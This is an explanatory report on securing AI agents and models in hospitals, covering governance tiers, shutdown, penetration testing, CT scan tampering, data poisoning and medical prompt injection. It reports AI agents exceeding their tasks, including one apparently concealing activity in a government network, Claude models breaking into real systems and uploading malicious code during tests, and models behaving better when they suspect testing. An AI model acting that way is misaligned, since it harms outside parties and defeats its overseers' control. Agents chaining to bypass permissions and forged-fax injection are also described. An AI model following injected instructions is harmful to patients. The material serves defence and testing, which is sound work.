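Recent surveys suggest that many hospitals have not caught up, although companies that sell remedies funded the surveys. The Semperis poll covered 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. Nearly half of the healthcare respondents said their organisations register and authorise AI identities separately from human ones, according to TechTarget. Only 27% were confident that they could fully recover if an AI agent exposed administrator credentials. Respondents also estimated that a third of their workforce had AI on local machines,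 where it can reach encryption keys.

Bettelheim reports that 28% of health organisations in the Imprivata survey had agents in live use and another 44% were testing them. Imprivata's chief medical officer recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time, which is consistent with the council's advice.

### What agents add

An agent can do harm with tools it is supposed to have. Suppose the hospital lets the discharge assistant message patients about follow-up appointments. A forged fax could then make the assistant tell a patient to stop taking a medicine. Least privilege doesn't solve this, because the task requires the messaging tool. The reviewers could restrict messages to fixed templates with blanks for the date and clinic.

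Agents can also exceed their task without an attacker's involvement. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network and appeared to conceal its activity.

One agent may use another to get around limits on its own access. An assistant that cannot change pharmacy records, for example, could bypass that restriction if it can ask a pharmacy agent to change them. The pharmacy agent should check what the original requester is allowed to do, and refuse if the assistant could not have made the change itself.

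Memory can carry data or instructions from one patient to the next. The original application in Kearns's study created one conversation at start-up and reused it for every request, so an injection by one user could retrieve another patient's report. In the new version, each agent starts a new conversation for each request. That suits a discharge summary, but an agent that follows a patient through weeks of treatment needs some memory, which the hospital should keep separate for each patient.

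The Health Sector Coordinating Council sets minimum controls for agents by risk tier. Each tier includes the controls above it.

| Tier | Typical agent | Added controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Administrative, no PHI | Action logs, defined tools, periodic review |
| Medium | Operational, limited PHI | Human authorisation for changes to records, quarterly access review |
| High | Close to clinical care, with PHI | Human involvement in clinical actions, real-time monitoring for unusual behaviour, annual red teaming |
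| Critical | Direct effect on patients | Human approval of each consequential action, continuous monitoring, formal threat model, shutdown drills |

This table is more lenient than the rest of the HSCC guide. Elsewhere, the council says that clinical orders should at minimum require human approval and that hospitals must test shutdown procedures for agents at least once a year. It does not limit either requirement to the upper tiers. A hospital that scored the discharge assistant as medium and read only the table could skip the shutdown test. Where the table and the rest of the guide disagree, reviewers should apply the stricter rule to any agent that can affect treatment.

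### How much a clinician's signature protects

Requiring a signature is a strong control against orders that nobody has seen, provided the EHR rejects unsigned ones. It is much weaker against incorrect orders, because a busy person has to notice the error.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that people also miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag. A clinician could therefore fail to notice that a draft omits apixaban.

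In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people doing a labelling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A more accurate assistant won't necessarily fix this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that better performance can come with misplaced trust. A doctor who has signed 200 good drafts has little reason to suspect the next one. An attacker can also choose an error that looks reasonable, so studies of ordinary mistakes may understate the risk.

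The screen can make the signature more useful. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations also help when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task unaided. Before the draft appears, the EHR could have the clinician select which high-risk medicines should continue, and then highlight any differences from the draft. Doing this for all twelve of a patient's medicines would use up much of the time the assistant saves, so a hospital might limit it to blood thinners, insulin and opioids. Even then, the signature should not be the only control against the forged fax.

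### Switching off and carrying on

Staff need a way to stop an agent partway through a task, hold its unfinished actions for review and preserve the evidence. The quickest way to stop the discharge assistant is to disable both accounts in the EHR, which staff can do without waiting for the vendor. They also have to withdraw its unsigned drafts, which would otherwise stay in the queue for somebody to sign.

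The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of an AI system's off switch. This makes it harder for an intruder to shut down a ward's software, but finding a second manager on a Sunday night could leave a compromised assistant running for another hour. Letting one person on duty pause the assistant and requiring two to restart it would be safer.

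Each clinical AI system also needs a written manual procedure, which the council wants hospitals to test at least once a year. It asks them to estimate the effect of losing the system for an hour, a day, three days and a week. Doctors could easily write discharge summaries by hand for an hour. After three days, slower discharges might leave patients waiting in the emergency department for beds, and doctors who had used the assistant for years might be out of practice. If forged letters caused the shutdown, staff must also check the charts before relying on them, because a handwritten summary can repeat a false entry.

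A hospital's discharge assistant, scribe and patient chatbot could come from three vendors that all use the same underlying model. An outage of that model would stop all three at once, and the staff meant to cover for one would have to cover for the others too. A backup product that calls the same model would be little use. The council recommends recording which model each product depends on and planning for simultaneous failures.

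### Two versions of the discharge assistant

Reviewers could ask whether the hypothetical assistant needs to write orders at all. A read-only version would show its summary and suggestions in a separate window, and the clinician would enter any changes in the EHR.

| | Read-only | Can file draft orders |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's work | Enters each change | Checks and signs a prepared list |
| Theft of the assistant's keys | Exposes charts | Exposes charts and allows misleading drafts |
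| EHR fails to enforce signatures | Gives a thief no way to place orders | Lets a thief place final orders |
| Forged fax | May mislead a clinician who trusts the summary | Puts the attacker's change one signature from the pharmacy |
| Ordinary mistakes | More typing errors | More orders signed unread |

The read-only version removes the most dangerous permission, write access, and leaves the EHR's own list in place unless somebody changes it. However, a clinician who believes the forged fax can still stop the apixaban. The version with write access can protect the list in the same way if it submits only proposed changes, which narrows the difference between the two. A sensible hospital would launch the read-only version first and allow draft orders once the other controls had passed their tests.

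Before the reviewers allow draft orders, they should require the EHR to reject every unsigned order, whichever software sends it. Existing medicines should continue until a clinician stops them, and any proposal to stop one should appear beside the fax it came from. A quarantined model should read all text from outside the hospital, including old letters in the chart. The conditions for launch would include a rehearsed shutdown and repeated attempts at the forged fax attack.

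Some risks would remain. An intruder at the vendor could read the vendor's log of past requests, and a well-written letter with a false but believable reason for stopping apixaban could pass every automatic check. A phone call to the clinic that supposedly sent the letter would probably expose it, if staff had time to call and didn't take the number from the fax.

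## Penetration testing around the AI in a working hospital

A penetration test of the hypothetical discharge assistant would check whether the finished system meets the architecture reviewers' conditions, such as the requirement that the EHR reject every unsigned order. Most of the work is testing ordinary computers and accounts, because an intruder who can edit a patient's chart or replace a model's file doesn't need to trick the model. Testing how the model responds to hostile text or altered images is a separate exercise.

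### From written permission to clean-up

Before testing begins, the hospital and the testers agree on rules of engagement, a document that records what the testers may do, where and when, and who can stop them. Somebody with authority over each system has to sign it. The hospital can sign for its own fax server, connector and accounts, but not for the vendor's cloud. If the testers found a key on the connector and used it to access the vendor's servers without the vendor's permission, they might be breaking the law, even though the hospital had hired them.

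For the discharge assistant, the rules might look like this:

| Rule | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Scope | The fax server, the connector, both service accounts and a test copy of the EHR |
| Excluded devices | Infusion pumps, ventilators, bedside monitors, laboratory analysers and anything in the same network zone |
| Live systems | Testers may read settings but may not create, change or sign anything |
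| Hours | Weekday mornings, when the ward pharmacist and the vendor's support staff are at work |
| Stop conditions | A device restarts, results reach the EHR more than two minutes late, a test record appears outside the test copy, or a ward asks for a halt |
| Clinical contact | A senior nurse who knows the timetable and can stop the test without asking IT |
| Captured data | Testers keep the smallest proof they can and report any real password the same day |
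| Clean-up | Testers remove everything they added, and hospital staff check |

Testers need a clinical contact because IT staff may see only that a server is running, while a nurse notices that the morning's blood results haven't arrived. They also need to check the list of excluded devices on the day of the test, since a pump that moved wards last week may have a new network address.

Some hospitals will want a covert test to find out whether their security staff notice an intruder. That is reasonable, but staff who believe the attack is real might disconnect a system that a ward needs. At least one person on duty in the security team should know about the test and be able to stop them from disconnecting it.

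Testers should do anything risky in the test copy. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to verify data flows, interfaces, access controls and logging outside the live environment before launch. It also warns that synthetic patient records, which software generates from real charts, can sometimes reveal the identities of real patients, and recommends checking for this before the data leaves the hospital. The warning applies here because an outside testing firm may well take the data away. For the discharge assistant, it would be simpler for staff to write records for twenty fictitious patients by hand, including several who take blood thinners.

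A test copy may not match the live system, however. If testers find that the order-writing account can file a final order in the copy, they shouldn't repeat the test in the live EHR, where the pharmacy might act on the order. They can instead compare the account's permissions in the two systems, which will usually show whether the live account could file the order too. The comparison is also useful when the copy rejects the order. If the live account has broader permissions, that rejection is weak evidence that the live system would also block the order.

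Cleaning up after a test is harder with AI than with ordinary software. The testers have to remove their accounts, tools and forged faxes, and any drafts waiting for a signature. But a forged letter may remain in a database that the language model searches, in an agent's memory or in the vendor's log. If the vendor later trains a model on that log, the test will have poisoned the training data. Testers can reduce this risk by putting the same unusual code in every document they create, so that staff and the vendor can search for it afterwards.

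The test report should give the route of each successful attack, the evidence for it, the model version in use and any parts that nobody tested. A clinician should add how each attack could affect a patient. The system owner then has enough information to arrange repairs.

### Why office techniques can disrupt a ward

Many standard penetration testing techniques can interrupt care in a hospital, though they cause little trouble in an office, where a person can wait or try again.

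| Technique | Likely effect in an office | Possible effect in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network for open services | Computers answer or ignore the scan | An old device with little memory freezes or restarts |
| Guessing passwords | A worker waits for an account to unlock | A locked service account stops laboratory results reaching the EHR |
| Intercepting traffic | A web page loads slowly | A monitor's alarm reaches the nurses' station late |
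| Flooding a server with requests | A booking site goes down for an hour | Sepsis scores stop updating |
| Adding a test record | A fictitious customer receives a newsletter | A doctor treats a false potassium result |

Clinical devices are fragile partly because their makers expected them to exchange a few kinds of message with a few known machines. A scan sends them messages they may never have had to handle. Many of the devices are also old, and hospitals often can't update the software without the maker's help.

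Testers can reduce the risk of disrupting care by studying a copy of the network traffic, reading a device's settings or testing a spare pump on a bench. These methods miss some flaws, and a spare pump may run different software from the pumps in use. A hospital should still limit testing to these methods for any device that is keeping a patient alive. If it needs stronger evidence, it can ask the manufacturer to test the device or test it while it is out of use for maintenance.

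### What AI adds to the scope

An existing test plan may cover the EHR and the image archive but leave out the systems where staff store, build and run models. The table lists the main systems to add, along with the connections that supply a model's data.

| Part | What testers look for | What an attacker could do to a patient's care |
|---|---|---|
| Model store (where the hospital keeps trained models) | An ordinary account that can replace a file | Install a sepsis model that rarely raises an alert |
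| Notebooks (documents in which data scientists write and run code) | Saved keys, patient data and missing passwords | Reach the training data and change its labels |
| Inference interface (where other software sends inputs to a model and receives its answers) | Requests that need no login | Submit false vital signs and obtain a reassuring score |
| Retrieval database (documents a language model searches before it answers) | Outsiders who can add or edit documents | Plant a false dosing guideline |
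| Service accounts | Shared keys and excess permissions | Place an order that no clinician has seen |
| Image interface (the link between scanner, archive and image reader) | Readable traffic and unverified senders | Alter a scan before anyone reads it |
| Record interface (the link that carries notes, results and orders) | Messages accepted from any sender | Change a result that both the model and the doctor rely on |

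Most of these weaknesses are familiar. Suppose a hospital keeps its sepsis model on an internal file server with a default password. A tester who knows nothing about the model might report the password but rank it below a fault on the public website, because outsiders can't reach the server. But an intruder could use the password to replace the model with one that raises an alert only at a risk of 90%, instead of 30%. Every screen would still work, so nurses would see fewer alerts but have no obvious reason to investigate.

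To prove the weakness, the tester only has to upload a harmless text file to the test copy and delete it. The tester then checks whether the hospital's software would run a replaced model. If the software checks the vendor's digital signature and rejects the altered file, the weak password still needs fixing, but an attacker can't use it to reach patients through an altered model. If nobody has switched on the signature check, the finding belongs near the top of the report.

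### The CT-GAN study and its hospital test

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* how an ordinary network weakness could change a diagnosis. They used a generative adversarial network, a type of image-generating model, to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. Their study combined an authorised penetration test in a hospital with a separate experiment on how doctors and software read altered scans.

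For the penetration test, the team intercepted traffic from a CT scanner in the hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's full permission. They scanned a medical dummy and captured the images on their way to the archive. The hospital's systems sent the scan twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but left the contents readable. Within ten minutes, the team had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. They reported the weaknesses to the hospital and to the supplier of its image archive.

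The reading experiment used scans from a public research collection. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. The researchers had added cancer to 30 scans, removed it from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. A cancer-detection model that had won a $1 million competition read the same scans. The table counts whole scans, based on the detailed results in the paper.

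| Type of scan | Reading | Three radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | Cancer | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | No cancer | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 |
| Unchanged, with cancer | Cancer | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| Unchanged, without cancer | No cancer | 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Mirsky and colleagues give higher success rates for removing cancer from scans, 94% in the introduction and 95.8% in the results. They also write that the attack fooled the software every time, although their table shows that the software still found cancer in four of the 30 scans. The detailed counts, which are still alarming, are safer to quote.

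Warning the radiologists helped only a little. After learning about the attack, they read 20 scans, and the attack still succeeded for 60% or 70% of the added cancers and 87% or 90% of the removals (the paper gives different figures in different places). They also suspected some genuine scans. When the researchers tried a cruder attack that automatically pasted a ready-made tumour into a scan, one radiologist identified all ten fakes but also rejected three genuine scans. The image-generating model therefore made the tampering harder to detect.

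The experiment probably overstates how often an altered scan would lead to the wrong treatment, because a hospital doctor may have an earlier scan to compare or may order a biopsy. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would be unlikely to change the results because their three agreed closely, but agreement among three people is weak evidence of how specialists elsewhere would perform. But an attacker may not need the patient to have an operation. A false cancer diagnosis could frighten a patient for months, and the radiologists said that every added cancer would need follow-up.

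The study's two-part design is a good model for other hospitals. The researchers used the dummy to show that an attacker could reach the scans and the public collection to show what altered scans could do, so they never had to alter a patient's images. The rules for the hospital test are a weaker model. The paper describes permission and disclosure but mentions neither stop conditions nor a clinical contact, although a faulty interception device could have disconnected the scanner. Testers who collect real passwords also need to agree beforehand how they will store them and how quickly staff will change them.

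Detection has improved since 2019. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) introduced a collection of fake images from twelve generators across six types of medical imaging, along with a detector that was more accurate than human experts. A small change within a genuine scan may be harder to find than a fully synthetic image, so a hospital should test such a detector on both. More kinds of AI now read medical images. *GazeVaLM* (2026) gave radiologists and six general-purpose AI models the same real and synthetic chest X-rays to diagnose and then to sort into real and fake.

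Prevention is still better than detection. A scanner can add a digital signature to each scan, and the viewing software can reject any scan that was changed after signing. The standard format for medical images allowed this in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use it. Their archive supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told them its hospitals did not encrypt internal traffic because doing so was "not common practice". The Health Sector Coordinating Council now lists encryption in transit as a baseline requirement for all AI data. A tester should inspect the traffic itself, because the hospital in the 2019 test would have passed a check limited to whether the connection to its archive used an encryption protocol.

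### What US rules require

The Security Rule, the part of the US health privacy law HIPAA that protects electronic patient data, sets no deadline for hospitals to carry out penetration tests, but it does require an accurate and thorough risk analysis. According to the US health department's proposal to revise the rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), such an analysis already involves listing technology and working out where patient data is held and how it moves. A hospital that has never listed its AI systems would therefore struggle to show that its analysis was thorough.

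The proposal would explicitly require a penetration test at least once every 12 months and a vulnerability scan, an automated search for known flaws, at least every six months, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*. It would also require network segmentation and, with limited exceptions, encryption. At present, a hospital can forgo encryption if it documents why encryption is not reasonable in its circumstances and adopts an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

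None of this is in force. HHS received about 4,700 comments, and in December 2025 more than 100 hospital systems and other health organisations asked it to withdraw the proposal, mainly because of cost and short deadlines. In March 2026, the director of the office that enforces HIPAA said it had not decided which changes, if any, to adopt, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. The government's regulatory agenda once gave May 2026 as the target for final action, but Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* reports that it now gives July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that this date is only an estimate.

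According to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), HHS was still assessing the changes in November 2026 and could issue either a final rule or a new proposal. If it published the existing version in July 2027, the rule would take effect 60 days later and hospitals would have another 180 days to comply, so the duty to test would begin in early 2028. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a December 2026 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers a new HIPAA rule, but that rule concerns the separate Privacy Rule.

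The council's voluntary guide includes attacks specific to AI in its independent tests of high and critical systems, whereas a hospital might meet a general yearly requirement without testing a model at all. But the guide sets no fixed interval for these penetration tests and recommends only a frequency that suits the risk. A hospital could reasonably use the proposed 12 months as a maximum and test again after any major change to the model or its connections.

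The guide lets poorer hospitals use a vendor's test report and evidence of repairs if they also test their own connections. This is sensible, since fifty small hospitals gain little by each paying for a penetration test of the same cloud service. It becomes dangerous if a hospital relies on the vendor's report and skips its own tests, because the vendor cannot know whether the hospital's fax server has a default password or whether its EHR enforces signatures.

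For the discharge assistant, a small hospital could begin with four checks in the test copy. Staff would send a forged fax, try to file an unsigned order with the writing account, request another patient's chart with the reading account, and search the connector for unprotected keys. A competent engineer could probably do these checks in a day or two with help from a nurse. They would cover the routes that a vendor's report is most likely to omit, but they wouldn't replace a full test.

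### AI as tester and attacker

AI models can now do much of a penetration tester's work. In October 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether its maker had fixed it, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Hospitals therefore couldn't tell from the announcement whether they were affected.

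Argon was also better than an earlier Google security model at mapping live web systems, finding weaknesses in them and producing evidence of those weaknesses, in tests without access to the source code. These are the main steps of an ordinary penetration test, so a hospital that could afford one test a year may soon be able to run one after every update. Google is giving vetted defenders early access, including to a version without the usual restrictions on cyber work.

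Hospitals had a similar concern earlier in the year, when Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected companies because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida as saying that healthcare seemed to be missing from the list of partners. Jefferson Health planned for same-day repairs, and the technology chief of University Hospitals in Cleveland thought software might soon change every night.

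Faster repairs are necessary, but they make a yearly test less useful because the system may change within a week of the test. They also create clinical risk if staff install an update before checking that results still reach the right chart. Hospitals could save the attacks from each penetration test and rerun them automatically in the test copy after every change. Some equipment will never receive a repair, which is why the technology chief of Yale New Haven Health stressed network segmentation and practice for outages.

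Attackers can use the same abilities. People with little security training had used Mythos to produce working attacks overnight, according to a May 2026 report by Quest Diagnostics and Health-ISAC, which health companies use to share information about threats. Becker's Hospital Review says the report compared Mythos to earlier tools that professionals built for security testing and criminals later adopted.

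The same month, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password bypass the second login step in a web administration tool. It was a logic error, a kind that Google considers current models especially good at finding, according to The Insider's *Google впервые зафиксировала использование AI для создания эксплойта уязвимости «нулевого дня»*. An EHR that checks for a signature on the clinician's screen but accepts unsigned orders from other software has the same general type of flaw.

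On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and believed that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. On 5 December, Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* reported campaigns against critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes healthcare. The centre's assessment gives a hospital with a limited budget a strong reason to fix default passwords and exposed keys before paying for more exotic tests.

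### Keeping an AI-run test contained

An AI tester can also leave the system it is supposed to test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

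A clearer instruction may not solve this. The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to a situation they believed was real.

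Hospitals should be especially careful about telling a model that every patient in a test is fictitious. If the model found a route from the test copy to the live EHR, it might treat real charts as part of the exercise. The network has to block any such route, whatever the model has been told. Before the test, an ordinary program should try to reach the internet, the live EHR and the clinical devices from the machine the AI will use. If any attempt succeeds, the test should not start.

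Complete isolation is difficult because the most capable models usually run in their makers' clouds. The hospital could keep the testing tools on a machine whose only outside connection is a small relay program that exchanges text with the model. Anything the model reads would still leave the building, which is another reason to use fictitious patients and temporary passwords. The discharge assistant also needs a connection to its vendor. The vendor could provide a separate test service, or the testers could replace the assistant's language model with a program that returns prepared drafts, since most of this test concerns the accounts and computers around the model.

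On the live network, a person should carry out each step, even if an AI suggested it, although this will be slower. A tired tester may still approve a bad suggestion, so the rule against changing live systems should apply here too. The hospital also needs a way to stop the test that doesn't depend on the AI. A network engineer who can disconnect the testing machine, and a nurse who has the engineer's phone number, would be enough.

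## Testing the model: poisoned data, altered inputs and prompt injection

For the penetration test of the invented discharge assistant, the hospital could replace the language model with a program that returns prepared drafts. AI red teaming needs the real model because the testers are trying to change what it writes. They may succeed without breaking into anything. For example, a fax could make the assistant leave out a blood thinner even though every computer and account involved worked as intended.

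### Deciding what counts as a success

A penetration tester who opens another patient's chart has plainly succeeded, but a red teamer who gets a strange draft from a model needs a clinician to judge whether it could hurt anyone, and needs to know what the model would have written without the attack. Sakib and colleagues count an attack on a medical question as successful only if the model answers correctly without it and gives the attacker's chosen answer with it. This excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway, but it also excludes attacks that cause a different wrong answer from the one the attacker chose. A hospital should count those attacks as well.

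An attack's success rate does not measure the severity of the harm. *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 medical test cases for prompt injection, rates the type and severity of harm separately, because an ordinary success rate can count an attack that makes a model copy the attacker's formatting the same as one that makes it recommend a dangerous dose.

For high and critical systems, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wants red teamers to find out whether an attacker can:

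- manipulate outputs with crafted inputs, including injected instructions
- get around the model's safety controls, which is known as jailbreaking
- extract training data or PHI, or reconstruct sensitive features of the training data
- induce harmful clinical recommendations
- reach data or systems beyond the AI's permissions.

The council wants this testing done before launch, after material updates and at least yearly. Hospitals can use their own qualified staff, hire a specialist firm or ask the vendor for an independent report. Those that rely on a vendor's report should still test prompt injection themselves.

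### Altered images and measurements

To test an image-reading model, the team slightly alters images that the model reads correctly, counts how often its answer changes, then repeats the test with larger alterations. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applied this procedure to software that stands in for a human reader when engineers choose CT scanner settings. The study then retested the software with several defences. The most effective was to generate new altered images throughout training.

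How a tester can attack the model depends heavily on their access to it. In a white-box test, the tester can see the model's weights and calculate which pixels to change. In a black-box test, the tester can only submit images and read the model's answers. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes both kinds of test as important for safe deployment. It also cites evidence that one pattern of changes can fool a model on many images, and that training a model on altered images doesn't fully remove the weakness.

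In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), a white-box attack made a COVID-19 image classifier fail without changing any pixel by more than 2.1% of the full brightness range. Blurring the images to remove the attack lowered the score from 61.3% with no defence to 34.7%. According to the paper, compression and differences between scanners cause changes of similar size, but this doesn't support its conclusion that hospital systems may already be failing in ordinary use. An attacker chooses the direction of every change to push the model towards a wrong answer, while ordinary noise isn't directed in this way. A hospital can check its own system by adding the same amount of random noise to its test images.

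An attacker also needs a way to get the altered image to the model, such as intercepting unencrypted hospital traffic, as the CT-GAN team did. A white-box result therefore shows what an intruder could do with a copy of the model and access to the scans.

For a sepsis score, the tester alters measurements instead of pixels, looking for the smallest believable change that prevents an alert, such as a slightly higher blood pressure or a missing laboratory result. The tester should keep every value physically possible, as researchers did when they attacked glucose predictions. A nurse can then say which false values would look wrong at the bedside.

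### Tracing the claims about poisoned data

A poisoned model often contains a backdoor, so it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of the training set's size, typically with success rates of at least 60%. They ran no attacks themselves. Most of their main figures come from general AI research, and several mean something different in the original experiments.

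One estimate for language models that write clinical notes is that an attack needs 250 to 500 poisoned samples and succeeds 60–80% of the time. The source cited for it, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), used no clinical text. Wan and colleagues added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to the training data for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. After training, the models misclassified nearly all negative passages that contained the trigger, "James Bond". The attacker had to contribute training examples but did not need to see the model's weights. The training set had only about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned ones made up around 2%.

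The figures for clinical decision support come from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker in that paper is an annotator, one of the people who rank a model's answers during training. Those rankings train a reward model, which then guides the language model's training. Corrupting 0.5% of the rankings (212 examples) was enough to damage the reward model, but the backdoor usually carried over to the finished language model only when the attacker corrupted about 5% (more than 2,000 examples). Abtahi and colleagues report success with less than 1%, which is true only for damaging the reward model.

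For medical images, the review gives a figure of 100 to 500 samples and cites a later version of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The original experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs. The digit attack succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, and the attacker controlled the whole training process. A radiology technician who can add a few images has far less control. The review's row on vision transformers, a newer type of image model, cites a 2018 paper, published two years before researchers introduced the design.

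The claim that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share has better support, at least for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Poisoning worked at every size with 250 documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but not with 100. The attacker only had to get documents into the training data, which for many models comes from the public web. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model write gibberish, which a doctor would notice at once, and in a smaller experiment it made a model comply with harmful requests. Neither experiment tested whether poisoning could cause a subtle clinical error.

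More recent work does show that backdoors can affect medical images. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), an attacker who could alter 1% of the training data for a pneumonia classifier succeeded on 98.9% of images with the trigger. The paper's detector separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly on that dataset. But on a set of everyday photographs, it had a blind spot in a case where the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak reassurance.

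An attacker may not need to change the main model or its original training data. Developers sometimes adapt a general medical image model to one task by training a small add-on, called a prompt. *BAPLe++* (2026) describes how a dishonest service provider could put a backdoor in the add-on, or how an attacker could publish a backdoored add-on for others to download. The model's file stays the same, so a digital signature on it would still be valid. Hospitals should therefore require signatures on add-ons too.

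Poisoning a document library takes less access than either. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested models that look up reference material before answering questions about medical images. On true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o scored 67.4% without a library and 89.6% with a clean one. In one set-up, poisoning the library lowered the score to 77.9%. That was still higher than the score without a library, so a hospital that monitors only average accuracy might miss the attack.

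Testers can rarely find an unknown backdoor by querying the model, because they would have to guess the trigger. A hospital that trains its own model can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a disposable copy and see whether its checks detect it. A hospital that buys a model has to rely on the vendor's evidence about where the training data came from, and on tests of any library or add-on the hospital controls.

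### Checking whether a model reveals its training data

Testers can measure membership inference by giving a model some records from its training data and an equal number of similar records from outside it. They then use the model's confidence to guess which records were in the training data. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a clearly higher score means that the model reveals something about who was in the data. The test requires a list of the training records, which usually only the developer has.

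To test whether a language model memorises patient records, the developer can add a few invented patients to the training data, each with a unique record number. The tester then types the beginning of one of these records and checks whether the model completes it. If it does, the model may also have memorised real patients' records. A hospital buying the model can only try prompts that seem likely to draw out memorised records, and finding none is weak evidence that the model has memorised none. The hospital should therefore also ask the vendor whether anyone has run the test with invented patients.

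### Prompt injection in medical advice

The most widely quoted success rate for medical prompt injection, 94.4%, comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). Lee, Jun and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice, and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without an attack. This made 216 dialogues, 108 of them with injected text.

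In each attack, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions used details of the case to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Others included invented research or guidelines supporting dangerous treatments, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. An attack counted as successful if the model then made an unsafe recommendation. The researchers also checked whether the bad advice persisted when the patient asked follow-up questions.

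| Model | Unsafe recommendation after the attack | Still present at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Without an attack, the models made unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 dialogues, so the injected text clearly caused most of the harm.

The paper reports a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the scenarios with the highest potential harm, but this figure appears to belong to the next category down. The paper lists five highest-harm scenarios, each run nine times, for a total of 45 runs. The detailed results show that three of these attacks failed, all involving thalidomide, so the rate should be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

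Lee and colleagues also tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It worked in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With only five runs per model, even five successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 55%. Newer models have since come out and could do better or worse.

The attacker in this study needs to change the patient's message before it reaches the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection requires no privileged access, which is true of a forged fax but not of the attack they tested. Their results show that these models readily followed hidden instructions, but not how easily an attacker could deliver them or how often a clinician would catch the result.

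### Two broader tests of medical language models

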